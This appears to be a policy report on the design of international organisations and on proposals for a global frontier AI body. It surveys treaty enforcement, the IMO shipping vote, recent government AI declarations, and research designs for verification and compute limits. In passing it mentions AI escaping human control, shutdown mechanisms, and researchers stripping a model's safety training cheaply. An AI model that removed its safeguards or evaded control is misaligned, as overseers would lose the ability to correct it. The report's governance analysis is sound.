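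*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores the formal authority of 76 organisations each year from 1950 to 2010. Pooling rose in 37 of them, fell in 12 and did not change in 27. Most of the change happened in bodies with low or moderate pooling. A weak body can therefore grow stronger, but those with the strongest voting rules mostly had them from the founding, with WHO among the few exceptions.

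### What the larger studies add

None of the seven conditions is present in all eight cases, and eight cases are too few to tell which conditions matter most. Larger samples reduce that problem but introduce others.

Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the UN's treaty collection, so her sample includes obscure ones that case studies miss. The average agreement in it does not set up an intergovernmental body. About half have a clause on settling disputes, and these clauses range from friendly talks to compulsory judgment. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements have such a clause, compared with about twice that share of the human rights agreements. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, also counts the agreements with a formal clause on punishment.

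| Subject | Agreements in the sample | With a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

Only six of the 234 offer help to members that struggle to comply. Two of the six, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, are among the eight cases, which could make such help look much more common than it is.

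An earlier study, *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008), found that almost half of the treaties it examined from the same UN collection delegate some task, most often settling disputes. Delegation to outside bodies was more common where the parties were numerous, diverse or uncertain, and where each was tempted to cheat. This supports the theory that states fit the design to the problem.

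Counting treaty clauses can miss powers that develop outside the text. Koremenos records the Montreal Protocol as offering assistance without punishment, yet its parties later set up a procedure that took away North Korea's trading rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause either, but Koremenos argues that its drafters left one out deliberately and that members understood punishment was possible. The Security Council later imposed sanctions on Iraq and Iran.

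Hooghe and colleagues measure how authority changes over time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24, and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. They compare the rise in delegation to replacing occasional arbitration with a permanent tribunal that private parties can use and that can authorise retaliation. Member states rarely delegated the final decision. Secretariats held it in only two cases, one of which was the coal and steel High Authority.

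The organisations that pool the most authority, such as ICAO and the IAEA, are global and deal with one kind of task. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *The Basic Set-Up*, explain this by distinguishing organisations with a narrow task, in which very different states can cooperate, from general ones, which rest on a sense of community. States can therefore agree to strong voting rules without being as united as Western Europe, though this does not show that a narrow task would be enough for them to accept the kind of control Euratom has inside companies.

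These scores measure formal rules. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) extends them to 2019, the year the WTO's appeals court stopped working. The WTO's treaty still provides for a standing court with binding rulings, so the scores would largely miss the collapse. Hooghe and colleagues also concede that their data cannot explain why states delegate.

### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

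*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines whether treaties achieve their aims. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. It found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and statistically pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

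Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and the sea, and security showed no measurable effect overall. In those five fields, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. There were also signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects.

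The result fits the trade bans of the Montreal Protocol and the market access that backs aviation standards. It fits the CFC-11 case less well, because there outside measurements exposed illegal production and China closed the plants without being penalised. An average across a field can also hide a treaty that works. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have had too little rigorous study to show a benefit.

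States choose their treaties and the clauses in them, so governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, a selection effect that Downs and colleagues described. Guzman argues in *The Cost of Credibility* that a compulsory dispute clause makes a promise more credible but leaves the parties jointly worse off when someone breaks it. The tariffs Brazil planned in the cotton dispute, for example, would also have hurt Brazil. States therefore have reason to avoid such clauses where they expect many breaches.

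The bias could also run the other way. If states add penalties where the temptation to cheat is strongest, as Koremenos argues, treaties with penalties face the hardest problems, and a simple comparison would understate what the penalties achieve. The meta-analysis cannot determine which bias is larger, because only assigning penalties at random would settle that, and no government would agree to it.

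A similar doubt applies to the finding that treaties have larger effects when measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation and early social pressure change governments more than legal duties do. But governments may also sign after deciding to change their policy.

### Death and departure

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) counted 561 international organisations created since 1815 and found that 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist. New organisations, small ones and those without central structures were more likely to disappear, often after an outside shock. On that evidence, all the surviving bodies in the table look fairly safe, since they are old, have central organs and mostly have very large memberships.

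In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals by individual states from 493 organisations since 1945. States tended to leave when their preferences had drifted from those of other members, or when others had left. Nationalism at home was not the main cause. The World Tourism Organization and the International Whaling Commission have lost the most members.

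An organisation can also keep its members, staff and headquarters but lose the power that made it important, as the WTO has. Debre (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, observes that scholars had not systematically established whether attacks on organisations gradually weaken them, a question that counting dissolved organisations and member withdrawals does not answer.

### How powers are lost

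States rarely repeal a power, because amending a treaty usually needs many ratifications. It is easier to withhold something the power depends on, as the United States did at the WTO by blocking the appointment of judges. The ISA has a similar weakness, because no single government can block a licence but any one can block the mining code. In both cases, the founders removed the veto from one decision but kept it for another on which the first depended.

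International organisations also depend on their members' money. Hooghe and colleagues find that between 1975 and 2010 members became more willing to act against those that do not pay, often without giving the debtor a veto. The usual penalty is the loss of a vote, which matters little to a government that is leaving anyway, as the United States did when it left WHO with its dues unpaid. Members that stay can threaten not to pay in order to get what they want, as the OPCW's removal of its director-general in 2002 suggests.

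A state can also bypass an international body. American permits for seabed mining would leave the ISA's rules intact but reduce the number of companies that operate under them. Bypassing a body can preserve a power too, as the WTO's interim appeal arrangement preserves appeals among its participants.

### The American withdrawals of 2025–26

The United States has used its freedom to leave international bodies and agreements more than any other large country in the past two years. President Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. According to the United States, both exits took effect in January 2026. The United States also stopped taking part in the UN Human Rights Council and gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave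 66 more organisations and programmes, 31 of them linked to the UN.

Most of the 66 organisations on the American list could not bind anyone, so the list fits badly with some scholars' expectation that powerful organisations provoke more exits, especially by democracies, where voters resent rule from outside. The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research, and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which gathers statistics. UNESCO has no national veto in any of the six areas that Hooghe and colleagues score, but it has little power over what governments do at home.

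Among the eight cases, the United States has left only WHO, and it never joined ISA. It remains in ICAO, the IAEA, the OPCW, the Montreal Protocol and the WTO. Those five give it something it would lose by leaving, such as inspections of its rivals, markets for its companies or a veto over judges. When it left WHO, it lost outbreak data but faced no trade ban. This suggests that what members would lose by leaving protects a body better than modest powers do. A dissatisfied major power may therefore stay in a valuable body and obstruct it, which can do more damage than leaving.

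When a large member leaves an organisation, others can follow, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would predict. Argentina left WHO two months after the United States, but no wider exodus had followed by late 2026.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization met many of the conditions for a new power. It is well established, has 176 members, and ranks in the top tenth of Hooghe and colleagues' sample for pooling. Members had long accepted that its technical rules take effect unless enough members object. Since 2019 large ships have had to report how much fuel they burn. The treaty on pollution from ships requires parties to give ships from non-parties no better treatment in their ports, so shipowners could not avoid the rules by registering their ships in a state that stayed out.

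In April 2025 IMO members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would limit the greenhouse gases per unit of energy in ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go to a fund for cleaner shipping and poorer countries. The framework would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

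Formal adoption of the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in October 2025 needed two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. Before the meeting, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, as India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* reported. A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, so opponents could stop adoption without a vote on the framework itself.

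The talks recovered for a while. Nearly 100 delegations spoke at a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026, after which the secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said members were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework survived a September round largely intact. Five more days of negotiation in late November failed, and the environment committee decided not to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries still backed the core design.

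Members instead approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text replaces the framework's two limits with one that would later split in two, but gives no date or figures. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping projects and keeping the returns, so a shipowner might profit from missing a target. Talks continue in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply before 2030. Tonga warned that the text only delays the main arguments. The European Commission presented the outcome more favourably, as an agreement on measures to cut emissions, but did not use the framework's name, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

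The missing condition was the consent of a leading state. Because the rules would have applied to American ships in foreign ports, the United States could not escape them by staying out, so it had more reason to stop them before adoption. The industry's concentration helped the United States. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world fleet by tonnage, and Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi* cites American threats against all three. An observer from a German conservation group counted Liberia and Panama among the framework's opponents in December. The threats may not be the only reason for their opposition, since their registries earn their income from shipowners.

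Germany's shipowners had supported a global rule because they already face stricter ones in Europe. From 2027 the European Union's carbon market will require shipping companies to pay for all the emissions it covers, whether or not the maritime organisation agrees on a price.

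## Proposals for an international AI body

The United States, which threatened tariffs to stop a global charge on ships' emissions, also opposes international rules for AI, but other governments have begun to propose them. In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries asked UN members to consider an institution for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments' proposals are short and do not specify the institution's powers. Researchers have published much more detailed designs, ranging from a body that sets standards to a worldwide limit on training new models.

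### What exists in December 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They had published a first thematic brief by September. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views.

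Several countries run institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China, formed a network of these institutes in November 2024 to compare methods. The network has no authority over developers, and its members mostly test models by agreement with the companies that make them.

China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents after a summit in Washington, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a dialogue on AI for November. The two sides had not yet settled how the channel would work when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

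The Shenzhen meeting produced a second understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted no major military operation to start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The two governments have yet to define a major operation, so each could interpret the promise in its own way without breaking it.

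None of these arrangements can make a binding rule or send an inspector anywhere.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official page lists 22 signatories at the launch, representing the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, which may be why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate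 de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), though attending did not mean signing.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to look into founding an international institution that would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model's abilities pass an agreed level.

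Some accounts made the call sound firmer than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, said it was for binding international oversight, but the text does not use the word "binding" and is only a request that governments explore the idea. The call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no global testing, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

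News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The text does not fully support this comparison, because IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter declared plants, whereas a body that "enables" verification might only supply methods for national testers. Stubb described the role in similar terms in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying the new bodies should follow how others verify the standards.

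The most original part of the proposal is convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a threshold is based on what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, whereas a compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train it. Officials can estimate computation before training begins, but they can learn about capabilities only by testing the model. The institution would therefore depend on testers having access to models, which the call's first request is meant to secure. The signatories do not say who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold, or whether the states that met could do anything beyond discussion.

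The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison or fines in the billions for offenders, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The European Commission can already demand information from the developers of the most capable models on the European market and fine them. The two approaches are compatible, because most of the call's demands on companies and governments need no new treaty. A new institution would matter more for countries that have neither such laws nor the power to enforce them.

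### Singapore, Paris and Manchester

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", Garekar reported. A framework convention sets out principles and creates regular meetings, and leaves specific duties for later agreements. Ozone negotiators followed this sequence with the Vienna Convention and then the Montreal Protocol. Balakrishnan said the world might also need an institution to set technical standards, and cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. He thought it was "too late to call for a halt", given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

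President Emmanuel Macron of France instead brought companies into the agreement. Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration at his online meeting on 9 November. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

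The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test methods and results. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting models down, including models that they are still training or use only internally. Governments promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. These commitments are more specific than the Finnish-Norwegian call, but the declaration contains no plan for a new international institution and leaves standards to "competent national authorities". The signatories commit to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents, but agree only to explore whether a joint mechanism would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement had neither a timetable nor penalties, and that the Japanese prime minister thought states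 could monitor models in different ways.

Britain hopes to obtain a broader agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

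- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The compact would have to wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

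The compact's legal form is undecided. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising Politico's reporting, says Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did as G20 host after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates bank rules that members then write into their own laws. The G20 has no treaty and works by consensus, so Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. One insider told Politico that Britain might have to build something closer to a coalition of the willing.

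### Who has stayed out, and why

Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris declaration. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" because it would destroy AI's potential. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to be careful with the rest, VOA reported. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He joined Macron's online meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but did not sign. The American objection is therefore to outside control, and Washington has still discussed risks and made a bilateral arrangement with China.

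China's position is less clear. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, which is close to the language of the September call. But in July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a likely headquarters, and stressed that poorer countries should have access to the technology. China's wish to host the main institution gives it some reason not to endorse one proposed by others.

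Britain, France, India and Japan were also missing from the September call, Stanciuc reported. Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20, and Macron held his own meeting seven weeks later. Three of the four then signed the Paris text, which mentions the Finnish-Norwegian call with approval. Britain and Norway have since agreed to look for ways their initiatives can support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. These governments seem to be competing over who leads more than disagreeing about substance.

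### Four designs from researchers

The official texts leave open who would be regulated and what would happen to a country that broke the rules. Four research proposals answer these questions, though the earliest, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) by Lewis Ho and colleagues, does so only in part. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, followed a month later. In 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposed a conditional treaty, and Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

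| Design | Who is regulated | What triggers action | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | States, and developers through them | A model that could threaten other countries | Left open | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues: certification | States, for civilian AI | Oversight that falls short of the standard | A certifying organisation | Bans on imports and on supplies of chips |
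| Scholefield and colleagues: conditional treaty | Developers | Training above a compute threshold | A network of national institutes | A pause in development |
| Scher and colleagues: halt | States, chip owners, chip makers and researchers | Training above a fixed limit, or banned research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

### Ho and colleagues: four institutions for different tasks

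Ho and colleagues start from the jobs that need doing internationally and group them into four possible institutions, each addressing a different problem. This approach is similar to the theory of rational design, which Duncan Snidal, one of the co-authors, helped to develop.

The paper's proposed Commission on Frontier AI would help experts reach a common view of the technology's opportunities and risks. The UN scientific panel now does something like this, as does the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors. The Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems by buying them or helping to develop them. This could draw governments into a system of safety rules, much as the offer of nuclear fuel once led them to accept inspections, but it could also spread capabilities that people might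 misuse. The AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Companies might hesitate to share their models with it, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

Of the bodies that Ho and colleagues propose, only the Advanced AI Governance Organisation would regulate. It would set international standards for models that could endanger other countries and help governments implement those standards. Ho and colleagues suggest that it might also monitor compliance with a future agreement, but they do not design the agreement or its penalties. The Finnish-Norwegian call is for much the same organisation, with the added duty of convening states.

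### Trager and colleagues: certifying countries

Trager and colleagues explain how such standards could gain force without a central power to punish. Their International AI Organisation would examine countries instead of companies, and would certify those whose governments applied the international standards for overseeing civilian AI. National regulators would continue to oversee developers, as they oversee airlines under the aviation convention, so the organisation's staff would not need to enter private laboratories.

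Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to become certified. Participating states would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. Suppose a carmaker in a certified country designs its brakes with AI software from an uncertified one. Participating states would refuse the car, giving the carmaker reason to choose another supplier and the software company reason to press its own government for better oversight. States could also stop selling specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, which would discourage it from leaving others to bear the cost of the ban.

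The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so a government could still develop military systems outside it. They accept this limit because states seldom open military programmes to outsiders.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The arrangement has a precedent in finance, as well as in aviation and shipping. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members and no treaty, and its forty recommendations are not legally binding. Yet more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

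Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and whether its police, courts and banks apply them. If they find serious gaps, the members can put the country under "increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and agree with its government on a plan to fix them. A country that poses a greater danger goes on the black list, and the members ask every state to take precautions against it. In 2025 the black list contained Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The members decide by consensus, but one government's objection does not always block a decision. When Pakistan faced listing in 2018, press reports said that Türkiye alone still objected, and the listing went ahead.

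Banks do much of the enforcing. They face fines at home if they handle criminal money, so they check payments from listed countries more closely or stop dealing with them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a study by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The exact figure is uncertain because countries are often already in difficulty when they are listed, although the study tried to allow for this.

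Pakistan stayed on the grey list until October 2022, by which time it had completed 34 tasks, including changing its laws on terrorist financing and prosecuting senior militants. South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which all signed the September call, have also been on the list and carried out reforms to leave it. They have therefore experienced the kind of pressure that Trager and colleagues want to apply to AI. The United States has been a member from the start, and the importance of its banks and currency gives the lists much of their force.

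### Scholefield and colleagues: a conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals for international AI agreements published since 2023 and combined their common elements into a proposed treaty. The treaty begins with a compute threshold. The European Union already uses one: it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps).

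Under the treaty, a developer above the threshold would have to accept audits of the model's dangerous abilities, its security against theft, and how the company makes decisions about risk. Crossing the threshold would not itself breach the treaty. The developer could continue if the results were acceptable and would have to pause if they were not, which is why the treaty is called "conditional". Governments would commit in advance to stopping dangerous projects, without having to agree now on when AI becomes dangerous.

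A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order the pause. This would be a large change for the existing network, which compares testing methods. Each member would also first have to give its institute the legal power to order companies to stop. An American company, for example, would obey an American institute's order because American law required it to.

### Scher and colleagues: a halt led by the United States and China

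Scher and colleagues propose halting the advance of AI before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every task. They think developers could lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction. Countries would keep using existing models that are safe, and the halt would last until work on stronger ones could resume without those dangers.

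The agreement would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Smaller projects would be legal, but developers would have to declare those above 10²² operations and accept monitoring. A separate, lower limit would apply to further training of an existing model, since that can also make it more capable.

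Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, so the agreement would track the specialised chips that make large runs possible. Members would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how its owner used it. They would also monitor the factories that make new chips. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of 16 running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit:

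10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds

A data centre with 10,000 of the same chips would reach the training limit in about 28 hours. A rule about training therefore becomes a rule about who owns chips and where they keep them. A group could still hide a few small clusters, but training a model above the limit would take many of them or a long time.

Better methods could make a limit on computation ineffective, because developers get more capable AI from the same number of operations each year. Members would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Verifying that ban would be harder than counting chips, since a researcher needs little more than a computer. Scher and colleagues would rely on several overlapping sources, including interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

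The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would set up a technical body to track chips, inspect facilities and adjust the limits as methods improved. Members could respond to a breach with trade sanctions. If those failed, they could sabotage, seize or destroy the facilities involved, including those in countries outside the agreement. None of the other three designs provides for force. Scher and colleagues justify it on the grounds that they expect a single successful project anywhere to put every country at risk.

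When Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, they thought it would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but that there was no political will to do so. Governments would now have to apply it to models a year more advanced. If a halt allows existing models to stay in use, starting it later means that more capable models stay in use.

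## Design choices for an AI body, tested against the cases

The founders of an AI body would face six choices: which countries to include, whether to regulate states or companies, how fast the rules can change, who judges breaches, what inspectors may see, and what to do about a country that cheats or leaves. On membership, the halt that Scher and colleagues propose needs the United States and China to lead it, while the Finnish-Norwegian call began with twenty countries that included neither.

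### Wide membership or a small club

Treaties rarely have both many members and strict rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, illustrate this with the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Negotiators expected the US Senate to refuse binding targets, so they included few legal duties, which let the president accept the agreement without the Senate. The United States joined but later left anyway.

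The six founders of the coal and steel community chose strict rules and went ahead without Britain. The ozone treaty eventually combined strict rules with wide membership, but only after richer members agreed to pay the poorer ones' extra costs.

A rule on AI training that bound only the United States and China would reach roughly nine-tenths of the computing capacity in the world's large AI clusters. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of this capacity in 2025 and China about 15 percent. Misuse is harder to contain with so few members, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published it. Rules on use therefore need many more members than rules on training.

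Some researchers favour a club that offers benefits to its members. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one such plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Members would regulate their own developers, share the gains from AI widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Other scholars in Hatz's review warn that a club of advanced states would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They also point to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

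### A body without Washington and Beijing

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards, but needs the support of the United States and China. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think both governments recognise the risks, but each fears that its own restraint would help the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

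Without those two countries, a limit on training would cover about a tenth of the world's large clusters. The other members could still agree on test methods, share incident reports and set conditions for selling AI in their markets. They also have some influence over the supply of chips. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, is based in the Netherlands, which signed the September call. But ASML relies on American parts, and if the Dutch tried to use the company's position against the United States, they could face the kind of threats that helped to stop the shipping vote.

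Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate quickly. The eight cases suggest that crises mostly speed up the adoption of designs that officials have already drafted. A smaller group therefore has a reason to begin work on standards and inspection methods now, even if it cannot yet limit anyone's AI training.

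### States or companies

A treaty that addresses only states leaves each government to deal with its own companies, and possibly to protect them. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, illustrates the problem with the OPCW, which reported in March 2026 on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design and wants AI companies to work with it. But the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit test results or consult it before releasing a model. Anthropic has meanwhile advertised for its own specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, who would answer to the company.

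An international body may not need to give orders to companies to close this gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private plants by obliging governments to declare them and admit inspectors, and a new treaty could do the same for AI developers. Direct orders are faster, but the European Commission could put administrators into the Lingen nuclear fuel plant only because Germany accepted the authority of the European Court of Justice.

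Companies that rent out computing power could help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider checks that notification before granting access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the comparison with banks is weakened because developers can also run models on their own machines. Google and Meta, for example, own their data centres, so inspectors would have to deal with them directly.

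Rules for companies work worst once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone can then copy and run the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Under European Union rules, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change is significant, and such a small change falls far below that threshold. Licensing suits the few companies that train frontier models, but governments have mainly their ordinary criminal and liability laws to use against people who alter published ones.

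### How quickly the rules can change

Suppose an AI body requires outside testing of every model that scores above a threshold on a test of research ability. As models improve, ordinary ones pass the threshold and the testers fall behind, so the members want to raise the threshold to eight times the score of today's best model.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a score of this kind. AI models and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them. A model's score is the computation the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computation the model needed. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3. Leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would pass the new threshold after three doublings, or about nine months.

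The body's founders would have chosen the procedure for changing its rules long before this problem arose. The table applies four existing procedures to the problem. The last two columns show how much scores would rise between the day a new threshold was adopted and the day it took effect. For the aviation procedure, for example, the calculation is 2^(8 ÷ 3) ≈ 6.3.

| Procedure | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | Rise, doubling every 3 months | Rise, doubling every 14.6 months |
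|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation annex | About 2 years | About 8 months | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Ozone adjustment (1995) | At least 6 months | 8 months | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Health regulations (2024 amendments) | 28 months | 15½ months | 37-fold | 2-fold |
| Ratified amendment (Kigali, 2016) | About 7 years | 26 months | 460-fold | 3.5-fold |

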